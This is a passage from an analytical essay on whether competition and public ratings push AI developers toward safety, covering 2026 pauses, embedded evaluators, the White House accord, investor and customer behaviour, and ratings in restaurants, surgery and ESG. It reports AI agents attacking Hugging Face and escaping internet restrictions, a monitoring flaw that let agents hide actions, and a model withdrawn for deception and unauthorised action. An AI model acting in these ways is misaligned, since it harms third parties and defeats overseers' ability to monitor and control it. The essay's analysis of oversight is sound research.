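The order of events also looks like a race to the bottom. OpenAI loosened its framework first, Google DeepMind followed five months later, and Anthropic, which had made the firmest promise, followed five months after that. The loosening took ten months to spread across the three leading developers, compared with eight months for the original frameworks. Politics is a partial alternative explanation. Before Donald Trump returned to office, Nicol Turner Lee, a Brookings scholar, told FedScoop that there would be "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest". OpenAI loosened its framework three months into his term.

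OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence that a company could keep a promise to pause. It had found that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Its framework committed it to pause development at that point, and it did, for the first time in its history, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and much of the research on Astra stopped until it could meet tougher security standards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

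OpenAI announced on the same day that it would rewrite the framework. The new rules might well be stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes monitoring that is now mandatory for the most capable training runs and adds about 20 percent to the computing needed, which few companies would accept just for show.

So a pause of two weeks is possible in a competitive market. Anthropic's old promise was much larger because it had no time limit. If protection against the best hackers took two years to build, the company would have had to pause for that long. Anthropic probably would have broken the promise at the first serious test, and withdrawing it was more honest than keeping it and hoping. But the company could have replaced it with a smaller promise that it could keep, such as a fixed delay after a failed test, rather than leaving itself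 to decide whether to pause.

The race to the bottom is clearer in companies' promises than in their safeguards. Competition led companies to drop commitments about what they would do in the future, but they kept or expanded the protections they already had. The lost commitments still matter because, in the formal models, a company's restraint slows its rivals only if they believe it will last.

### Evaluators inside the companies

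By September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Amodei was asking for three steps instead of a framework. He proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and restates them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would take in embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also take them in.

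OpenAI had already begun to shift its position on slowing down before this apparent example of the race to the top working within a day. Earlier that week Altman had told staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other developers, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In July he had mentioned talking to White House officials about the need to adjust the industry's pace.

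OpenAI had tried embedded evaluators from 21 July to 11 August, hosting one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. They could publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed. The pilot began on the day OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company had probably planned the pilot before it knew all the facts about the attack.

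Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff with company computers and office space | Apollo Research sends six people for four months, and Transluce works for six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each assessor, such as one large training run for METR |
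| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, with no access to Slack and limits on which staff they may talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal models |

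The Anthropic details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and most of the OpenAI details come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo also can't publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused.

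Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. METR had asked to examine internal incidents and proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were bargaining with the company over small improvements in access.

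OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI calling the access "deep", which it is compared with the three weeks OpenAI gave earlier outside testers. OpenAI followed Anthropic quickly but with a weaker version, much as later companies did with the safety frameworks.

Anthropic's version of the pledge has limits too. Only METR has the fullest access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies choose their own evaluators, and Reuters found that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Competition therefore made the pledge attractive but also gave each company a reason to keep evaluators away from anything a rival might want.

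### Delays and proposals in November

OpenAI slowed down again in late September. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. It also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. On that account, OpenAI cancelled the release because of ordinary concerns about product quality, which in this case coincided with safety.

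On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is about a sixth to a quarter of that.

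The six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks' progress would have taken about twelve weeks in 2025. Anthropic says the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that these staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

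Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as improving capabilities, and must wait 14 days, and which counts as safety work, and need not wait. It kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The delay still seems real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The stated reason in the prospectus was to better protect the model's weights from theft.

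A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how far AI should exceed human intelligence and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each level of capability. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other developers were following comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this problem when companies can't see each other's work.

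The two proposals differ mainly over who decides. Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders could block the training or release of a model. OpenAI wants standards that companies agree on among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI named nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies.

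### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding than either proposal. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists as internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

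The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't set a danger threshold or require anyone to pause. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring described it as a light approach at a time of growing calls for regulation.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to have" the board committee meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't examined anything yet, so what the contracts cover will matter more than how many are signed.

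### Rivalry, incidents or regulation?

The summer's incidents best explain why the companies acted in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had competed for five years without giving any outsider continuing access on this scale, and both gave it within four months of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the attack and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that made the work urgent. The September pause followed another escape. Only the July pilot with METR and Redwood seems too early for the incidents to explain it.

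Political pressure did more to shape what followed. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it connected them with the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. California had sued OpenAI that same week over 80 alleged incidents of lost control. Expected legislation explains less, because Trump opposed new safety rules and no federal law was close. The companies had more reason to fear lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment than a new law. The incidents also led to much of this pressure, so the two explanations overlap.

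Rivalry explains the speed of Altman's promise. It may also have helped to produce the accord, which called for outside evaluation of all six companies 17 days after Anthropic volunteered it. Amodei would count that as the race to the top working through government. The Trump administration could equally have got the idea from the July attack or from evaluators, who had been asking for better access for years.

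Anthropic's training delay is the hardest step to explain. The company says no incident prompted it, and neither a law nor the accord required it. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the rules he wants, which fits the strategy of leading by example. But OpenAI had just paused training and cancelled a model, and Mowshowitz thought this left Anthropic ahead and in a position to show some restraint. Anthropic's February policy also still commits it to hold back only if it has a lead. The delay may therefore show that one company's pause makes it easier for the next to pause, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. OpenAI had paused first because its agents had escaped.

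The December deadline is a further test, because it also covers companies that had done less than Anthropic and OpenAI. If Meta or xAI hires its first continuing outside auditor in the last days of December, the accord will be a more likely cause than the example Anthropic set in September.

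## Whether customers, staff and investors reward safety

A safety grade affects a developer's business only if customers, employees or investors act on it. The most reliable way to test whether they would is an experiment in which people choose between products that differ only in safety. Real events, such as a boycott or a fall in a share price, are harder to interpret because other things usually happen at the same time. A company's own account of what its customers want is even weaker evidence. Almost all the evidence about AI developers comes from events and company statements.

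### Consumers and the Pentagon dispute

In a choice experiment, researchers could show people pairs of chatbots whose price, speed and safety grade vary at random. They could then calculate from people's choices how many dollars a month a better grade is worth to them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with FLI's or SaferAI's grades, or one that measures what people would pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely. A survey asking whether people would pay more for safer AI is a poor substitute, because they can say yes without having to pay.

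The closest thing to a real test came in February 2026. Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the refusal, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), which cites Axios.

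Atlas Daily took this as a sign that consumers reward principled stands, but a download chart doesn't show how many of the new users paid, how many cancelled ChatGPT, or how many were still using Claude a month later. Anthropic had also run two Super Bowl commercials in February promising that Claude would stay free of advertising, and the dispute kept the company in the news. Any loss to OpenAI could have been small. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users by June, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, so even 9 million departures would have been about 1 percent.

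The timing suggests that people were responding to Anthropic's refusal to help the government spy on Americans rather than to its efforts to prevent catastrophes. Only days before the refusal became news, Anthropic had weakened its main promise about catastrophic risk by dropping its unconditional commitment to pause. Claude still reached the top of the chart, and many of the new users had probably never heard of that promise. The refusal is a good reason to like the company, but it does little to prevent a pandemic or the theft of a dangerous model.

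Consumers may have more influence through their employers than through their own subscriptions. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in the prospectus for its share offering. Anthropic expects people who like Claude at home to ask for it at work. A burst of public goodwill could therefore lead to much larger sales later, but only if employers find their own reasons to buy.

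### What business buyers pay for

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises Dario Amodei's view that businesses look for models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim about what businesses want is plausible, because a buyer loses money immediately if an AI agent ignores its instructions and deletes a customer database.

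Companies' actual purchases are better evidence. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic must have handled less than half of the traffic, so its customers paid, on average, at least roughly twice as much as other developers' customers for the same amount of text.

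So some buyers do pay a premium for Claude, but they may be paying for better code rather than safety, and Vercel's figures don't separate the two. The growth of open models suggests that many other buyers want the cheapest model that can do the job. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Several of the best-known open models come from companies near the bottom of FLI's list, and the companies' low grades don't seem to have kept customers away.

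Anthropic's customers also move quickly to new models. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that tests for longer than its rivals is therefore holding back the product its customers most want. Still, Anthropic would not have lost 80 percent of its sales by delaying those models six months, because most customers would have kept using the older ones for a while.

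We can also look for an effect of the year's events on total sales. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and Yeni Şafak gives growth of 145 percent in the second quarter and 45 percent in the third. Together these figures imply roughly the following:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Safety news in the quarter |
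|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause and refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | The Commerce Department restricts two of its models |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | FLI publishes new grades; OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their agents |

Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the quarter after it weakened its policy and lost the federal government as a customer. Either event may have affected sales, but the growth in demand for AI obscures any effect.

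Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has a simpler explanation for Anthropic's slower third quarter than a penalty for the break-ins: customers disliked several Claude models, OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and the way Anthropic retained data from its Fable model caused problems. He thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. OpenAI admitted in the same quarter that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so buyers don't appear to have punished it much. But Anthropic had break-ins of its own to disclose, so a customer choosing between the two had little reason to switch because of them.

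Data retention, by contrast, is a safety issue that buyers seem to notice, because the data is theirs. A useful survey of corporate buyers would ask separately about reliability, privacy, security and catastrophic risk, and would have buyers rank these against price and performance. No published survey seems to do this.

A few buyers are large enough to make demands. Two corporate customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and could cut their purchases or leave, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. If one of them insisted on an outside audit, Anthropic would have to take the request seriously. But SpaceX would be an unlikely advocate for safety grades, because it owns xAI, which received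 an F from FLI.

### Governments as customers

The Pentagon dispute cost Anthropic little in direct sales. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so the contracts were worth less than $46 million if the same share applied that year.

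Anthropic was more worried about its other customers. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that warns other buyers off, and the company told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. It didn't say how many had done so. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

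A procurement rule could make a developer's sales depend directly on its grade. If an agency bought only from developers with at least a C from FLI, the July 2026 grades would have limited it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta would have had a clear reason to improve. No government seems to have adopted such a rule, whether based on FLI's grades or anyone else's. In February, the American government instead stopped buying from the developer with the highest grade because that developer had set limits on how customers could use its models.

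Besides withholding their own business, governments can restrict a developer's sales to other customers. In June, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. No boycott has come close to taking a leading model off the market, but the department didn't rely on a public grade in imposing the restrictions.

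### Staff

Employees are more likely than customers or investors to care about catastrophic risk itself. They understand the technology and can read a safety framework critically. A developer also can't easily replace its best researchers, and Anthropic listed the loss of key staff as a risk in its prospectus.

The company's workforce roughly doubled in the months after it dropped the pause commitment, from about 2,500 employees in March 2026, according to Atlas Daily, to about 5,300 at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz. The new employees either didn't mind the decision or thought the job's other attractions outweighed it.

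People also have a strong financial reason to join Anthropic. Its share offering should create thousands of paper millionaires, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A headcount doesn't show whether someone who joined in 2025 came for the safety work or the rising valuation. Even if more engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, we couldn't credit safety without also comparing pay, shares, the quality of the models and the number of friends who had already moved.

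Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that showed engineers descriptions of similar jobs and randomly varied the salary and the employer's safety grade. If engineers accepted $20,000 less a year to work for a company with a B instead of a D, a developer with 5,000 such employees could save up to $100 million a year by earning the B. There seems to be no such published experiment on AI developers, and no study of staff movements that isolates the effect of safety.

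According to Mowshowitz, some Anthropic staff also hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that Anthropic created to protect its mission. These employees could use their votes to defend a safety policy against commercial pressure or to help the founders remove an obstacle to growth.

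### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the public version of its prospectus, came out on 26 October. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June, so outsiders can't compare how the two companies describe safety to prospective investors.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length alone is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Warning investors about a problem also makes a company harder to sue if the problem occurs.

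A September draft of Anthropic's IPO filing described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It didn't disclose its safety spending, although it had said separately that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. According to Yeni Şafak, it also warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals.

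Anthropic also claimed an advantage in its prospectus, telling investors it believed that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. It had earlier written in its list of company values that the market already agrees. The claim may have become a prediction because lawyers check a prospectus more carefully.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, its managers expect shareholders to like the mission but not want to pay for it. The founders' letter fits that reading, since it called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization".

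The prospectus also describes a weakness in competing on safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the entire industry's reputation. Suppose five developers each have a separate 4 percent chance of such an incident in a year, and that any incident hurts all five equally. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5 percent. If one developer halves its own risk to 2 percent, that chance falls only to 16.8 percent. The careful company pays the full cost of the improvement but is still nearly as exposed as before, so it would gain more from rules that also bind the other four.

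### What investors did

Investors still wanted Anthropic's shares, which it priced at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November. The offering and a private placement raised more than $107 billion.

Most of this demand can be explained without safety. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times as high as a year earlier. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told Khaleej Times that some investors may simply not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Intropic, an analytics firm, expects up to 30 percent of the offered shares to be bought by the end of the year by index funds, which buy whatever is in their index. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which took part in the private placement, also sell Anthropic computing power or chips.

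A bad grade hasn't visibly hurt Anthropic's value either. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that one public grade of the company fell to 1.7 in October 2025 and stayed there while its value rose by more than $900 billion. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment, and about $1.5 trillion at the offering price in November. Investors may have valued it somewhat lower because of the grade or the broken promise, but revenue grew so fast that any discount is impossible to see.

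An event study could estimate how a safety grade affects a company's share price. Suppose Anthropic's shares usually move 1.5 percent when the Nasdaq index moves 1 percent. On the day Anthropic gets a bad grade, the index falls 2 percent and Anthropic's shares fall 4 percent. The fall in the index would account for 3 percentage points, leaving 1 point, or about $15 billion of the company's value, that the grade might explain. No event study of AI safety grades seems to exist. One was not possible for Anthropic before 19 November, because its shares had no daily market price, and FLI published its latest grades in July, before that date.

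The next edition of the index will be the first chance to try this with Anthropic, but one day's price change will be weak evidence. Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offering price on their first day of trading and lost half of that gain by the close. Nobody could detect an effect of 1 percent among swings of that size.

The clearest market reaction to safety news so far came in September. AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Dagens PS. Investors seem to have worried more about lost growth than about a catastrophe, since a slower pace should have eased fears of one. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so the shares that fell belonged to other companies, some of which profit when developers rush to buy chips and data centres.

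Investors also have little direct power over Anthropic. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, scored the company's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus appeared and thought the details could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. It didn't yet know whether the founders would control the company or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. According to the prospectus, the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters. Outside shareholders who think managers spend too much or too little on safety can sell their shares but can't vote the managers out.

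Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers may influence it more than its shareholders do. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a week, whether or not it has a new model to sell. A long pause would therefore be extremely expensive, even if every shareholder supported it.

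### Insurers

An insurer could reward safety by charging careful developers less, as car insurers do with careful drivers. It would have its own money at stake and could demand to inspect a developer's records. There seems to be no public example of an insurer basing a frontier developer's premium on its safety practices or grade.

Catastrophic risk may be too large for insurance premiums to reward safety. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A limit on cover reduces how much a careful developer saves on premiums. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and that its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 at a careful developer and 1 in 500 at a careless one. With full cover, a fair yearly premium would be $1 billion for the careful developer and $2 billion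 for the careless one. If insurers will pay out at most $5 billion, the premiums fall to $5 million and $10 million. The careful developer's yearly saving therefore falls from $1 billion to $5 million, which would hardly pay for a small safety team.

Insurance could still encourage care about smaller losses, such as a data leak or an agent that damages a client's systems. Business buyers already have reasons to avoid these losses.

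### Who could make a grade matter

Large corporate buyers are the most likely to reward a developer for a good grade on reliability, privacy and security. They have the money, and they suffer when a model falls short in these areas. But they can test a model on their own work, so they need FLI's letter grade less, and nothing suggests that they would pay for lower catastrophic risk.

Only governments have shown that they can penalize AI developers heavily enough to deter them from taking catastrophic risks, and the American government has used that power erratically. Staff have the right motives and could seriously harm a developer by leaving, but there is less evidence about them than about the other groups. Investors follow safety news closely and seem to care mostly about how it affects growth.

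Nobody has yet shown that customers, staff or investors change their behaviour because of a published grade. A rater that wants its grade to have consequences would probably do better to get it into one large government's purchasing rules than to publicise it to millions of chatbot users.

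## What public ratings did in other industries

Researchers can't isolate the effect of FLI's grades, partly because so few companies train frontier models. There are far more restaurants, hospitals and factories, and raters have often graded some of them but not similar ones. Economists can estimate the effect of a rating by comparing how the two groups changed.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, a county rule began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had scored the restaurants for years, but now customers could see the result. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used inspection and sales tax records to follow 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

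Hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County raised restaurants' inspection scores by an estimated 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its hygiene before the cards, but now an A brought in about 5 percent more than a B. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent to 83 percent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business. The evidence that kitchens were actually cleaner came from hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by about 20 percent relative to the rest of California.

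Officials and commentators cited the drop in illness in Los Angeles in most debates over adopting similar grades elsewhere. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, came to doubt that result while planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They calculated that hospital admissions there varied too much for them to detect even a 20 percent effect, which made them wonder why the effect in Los Angeles had been so clear.

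Ho and colleagues collected records covering many more years and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles, but by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When they applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found about the same "effect".

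Comparing Los Angeles with those counties instead of the whole state reduced the estimated effect of mandatory grades to zero. But the margin of error ranges from a fall in illness of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent, so the grades may still have prevented some illness. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but conceded that the decline was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for this spillover and found no significant evidence of it.

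Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. But without the evidence on illness, it is harder to rule out that lenient inspectors caused part of the rise in scores. The effect of FLI's grades is hard to judge for much the same reasons, since its panel has changed and there are new state laws.

### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient has information that isn't in the state's database. Surgeons could therefore improve their scores by turning away people who were sicker than their records showed.

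*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had found large improvements, but had looked only at people who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack.

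The report cards raised the share of these patients who had a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 percent. The increase was entirely among healthier patients. Among patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Yet when the researchers looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier studies had, death rates seemed to fall.

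The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm was greater, at least in the short run. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) adds that it is hard to separate surgeons' choice of patients from patients' choice of surgeons, because both happen at once.

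A hospital's death rate can fall while more patients die. In an invented example, a hospital operates on 100 low-risk patients, of whom 2 die, and on 100 whose extra risk doesn't show in their records, of whom 10 die. Its death rate is 6 percent. If it refuses half of the second group, 7 of the remaining 150 patients die, and the rate falls to 4.7 percent. But if a fifth of the 50 refused patients die without surgery, total deaths rise from 12 to 17.

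AI developers also choose what outsiders can score. A company could release a well-behaved model and keep a more capable, less predictable one for its own research, and public testers would see only the released model. The most capable model in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model. There is no evidence that any developer keeps a model private to protect its grade, but a rating that covers only public products gives developers a reason to do so. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem by examining internal models too, much as Dranove and colleagues followed patients who never had surgery.

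### Praise and blame for companies

KLD Research & Analytics was one of the first firms to rate large companies for socially conscious investors. When it began rating many more companies, researchers could study how the newly rated ones responded. Chatterji and Toffel (*How firms respond to being rated*, 2010) predicted that poorly rated firms would respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or expected to benefit more. An earlier version of the study, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covers the environmental ratings of more than 650 American firms. The firms that improved most had both a poor rating and inexpensive ways to improve.

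KLD's environmental ratings may also have influenced companies that it didn't rate. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that a company's toxic emissions tended to be lower when KLD rated more of its peers. The study covered both rated and unrated firms, according to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*. The strength of the link depended on the firm's own rating and on competition and regulation in its industry. This is close to a race to the top, but something else could have made whole industries cleaner while KLD was rating more of their members.

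KLD had less success with praise. In the early 1990s it labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5 percent of their pretax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies that missed the label didn't respond, and those that earned it cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared looking wasteful to shareholders, and they found that analysts and large investors eventually penalised favourably rated firms. Managers may also have taken the cut-off as a sign that 1.5 percent was enough.

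A careful AI developer could face the same problem, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders. If investors take a high safety grade as a sign of overspending, managers may prefer a grade only slightly above average. A poor grade is more likely to prompt a change, but only if the company has an affordable way to improve.

A rater's criticisms may also be more accurate than its compliments. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's environmental "concerns" summarised past pollution fairly well and helped somewhat to predict later pollution, but its "strengths" didn't predict pollution accurately. They could check this because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. There is no comparable public record of how often each AI developer's safeguards fail.

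Ratings are also less useful when raters disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' sustainability ratings of the same companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies usually correlate above 0.9. Measuring the same topic differently accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, covering different topics for 38 percent, and weighting topics differently for 6 percent.

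An investor who disagrees with a rating agency's weights can change them. But if two agencies looked at different evidence on how a company treats its workers, the investor can't easily settle whether it treats them well. A company with conflicting ratings can also advertise only the best one. The AI raters seem to agree somewhat more, at least on how the leading developers rank.

### The chemical industry's promise

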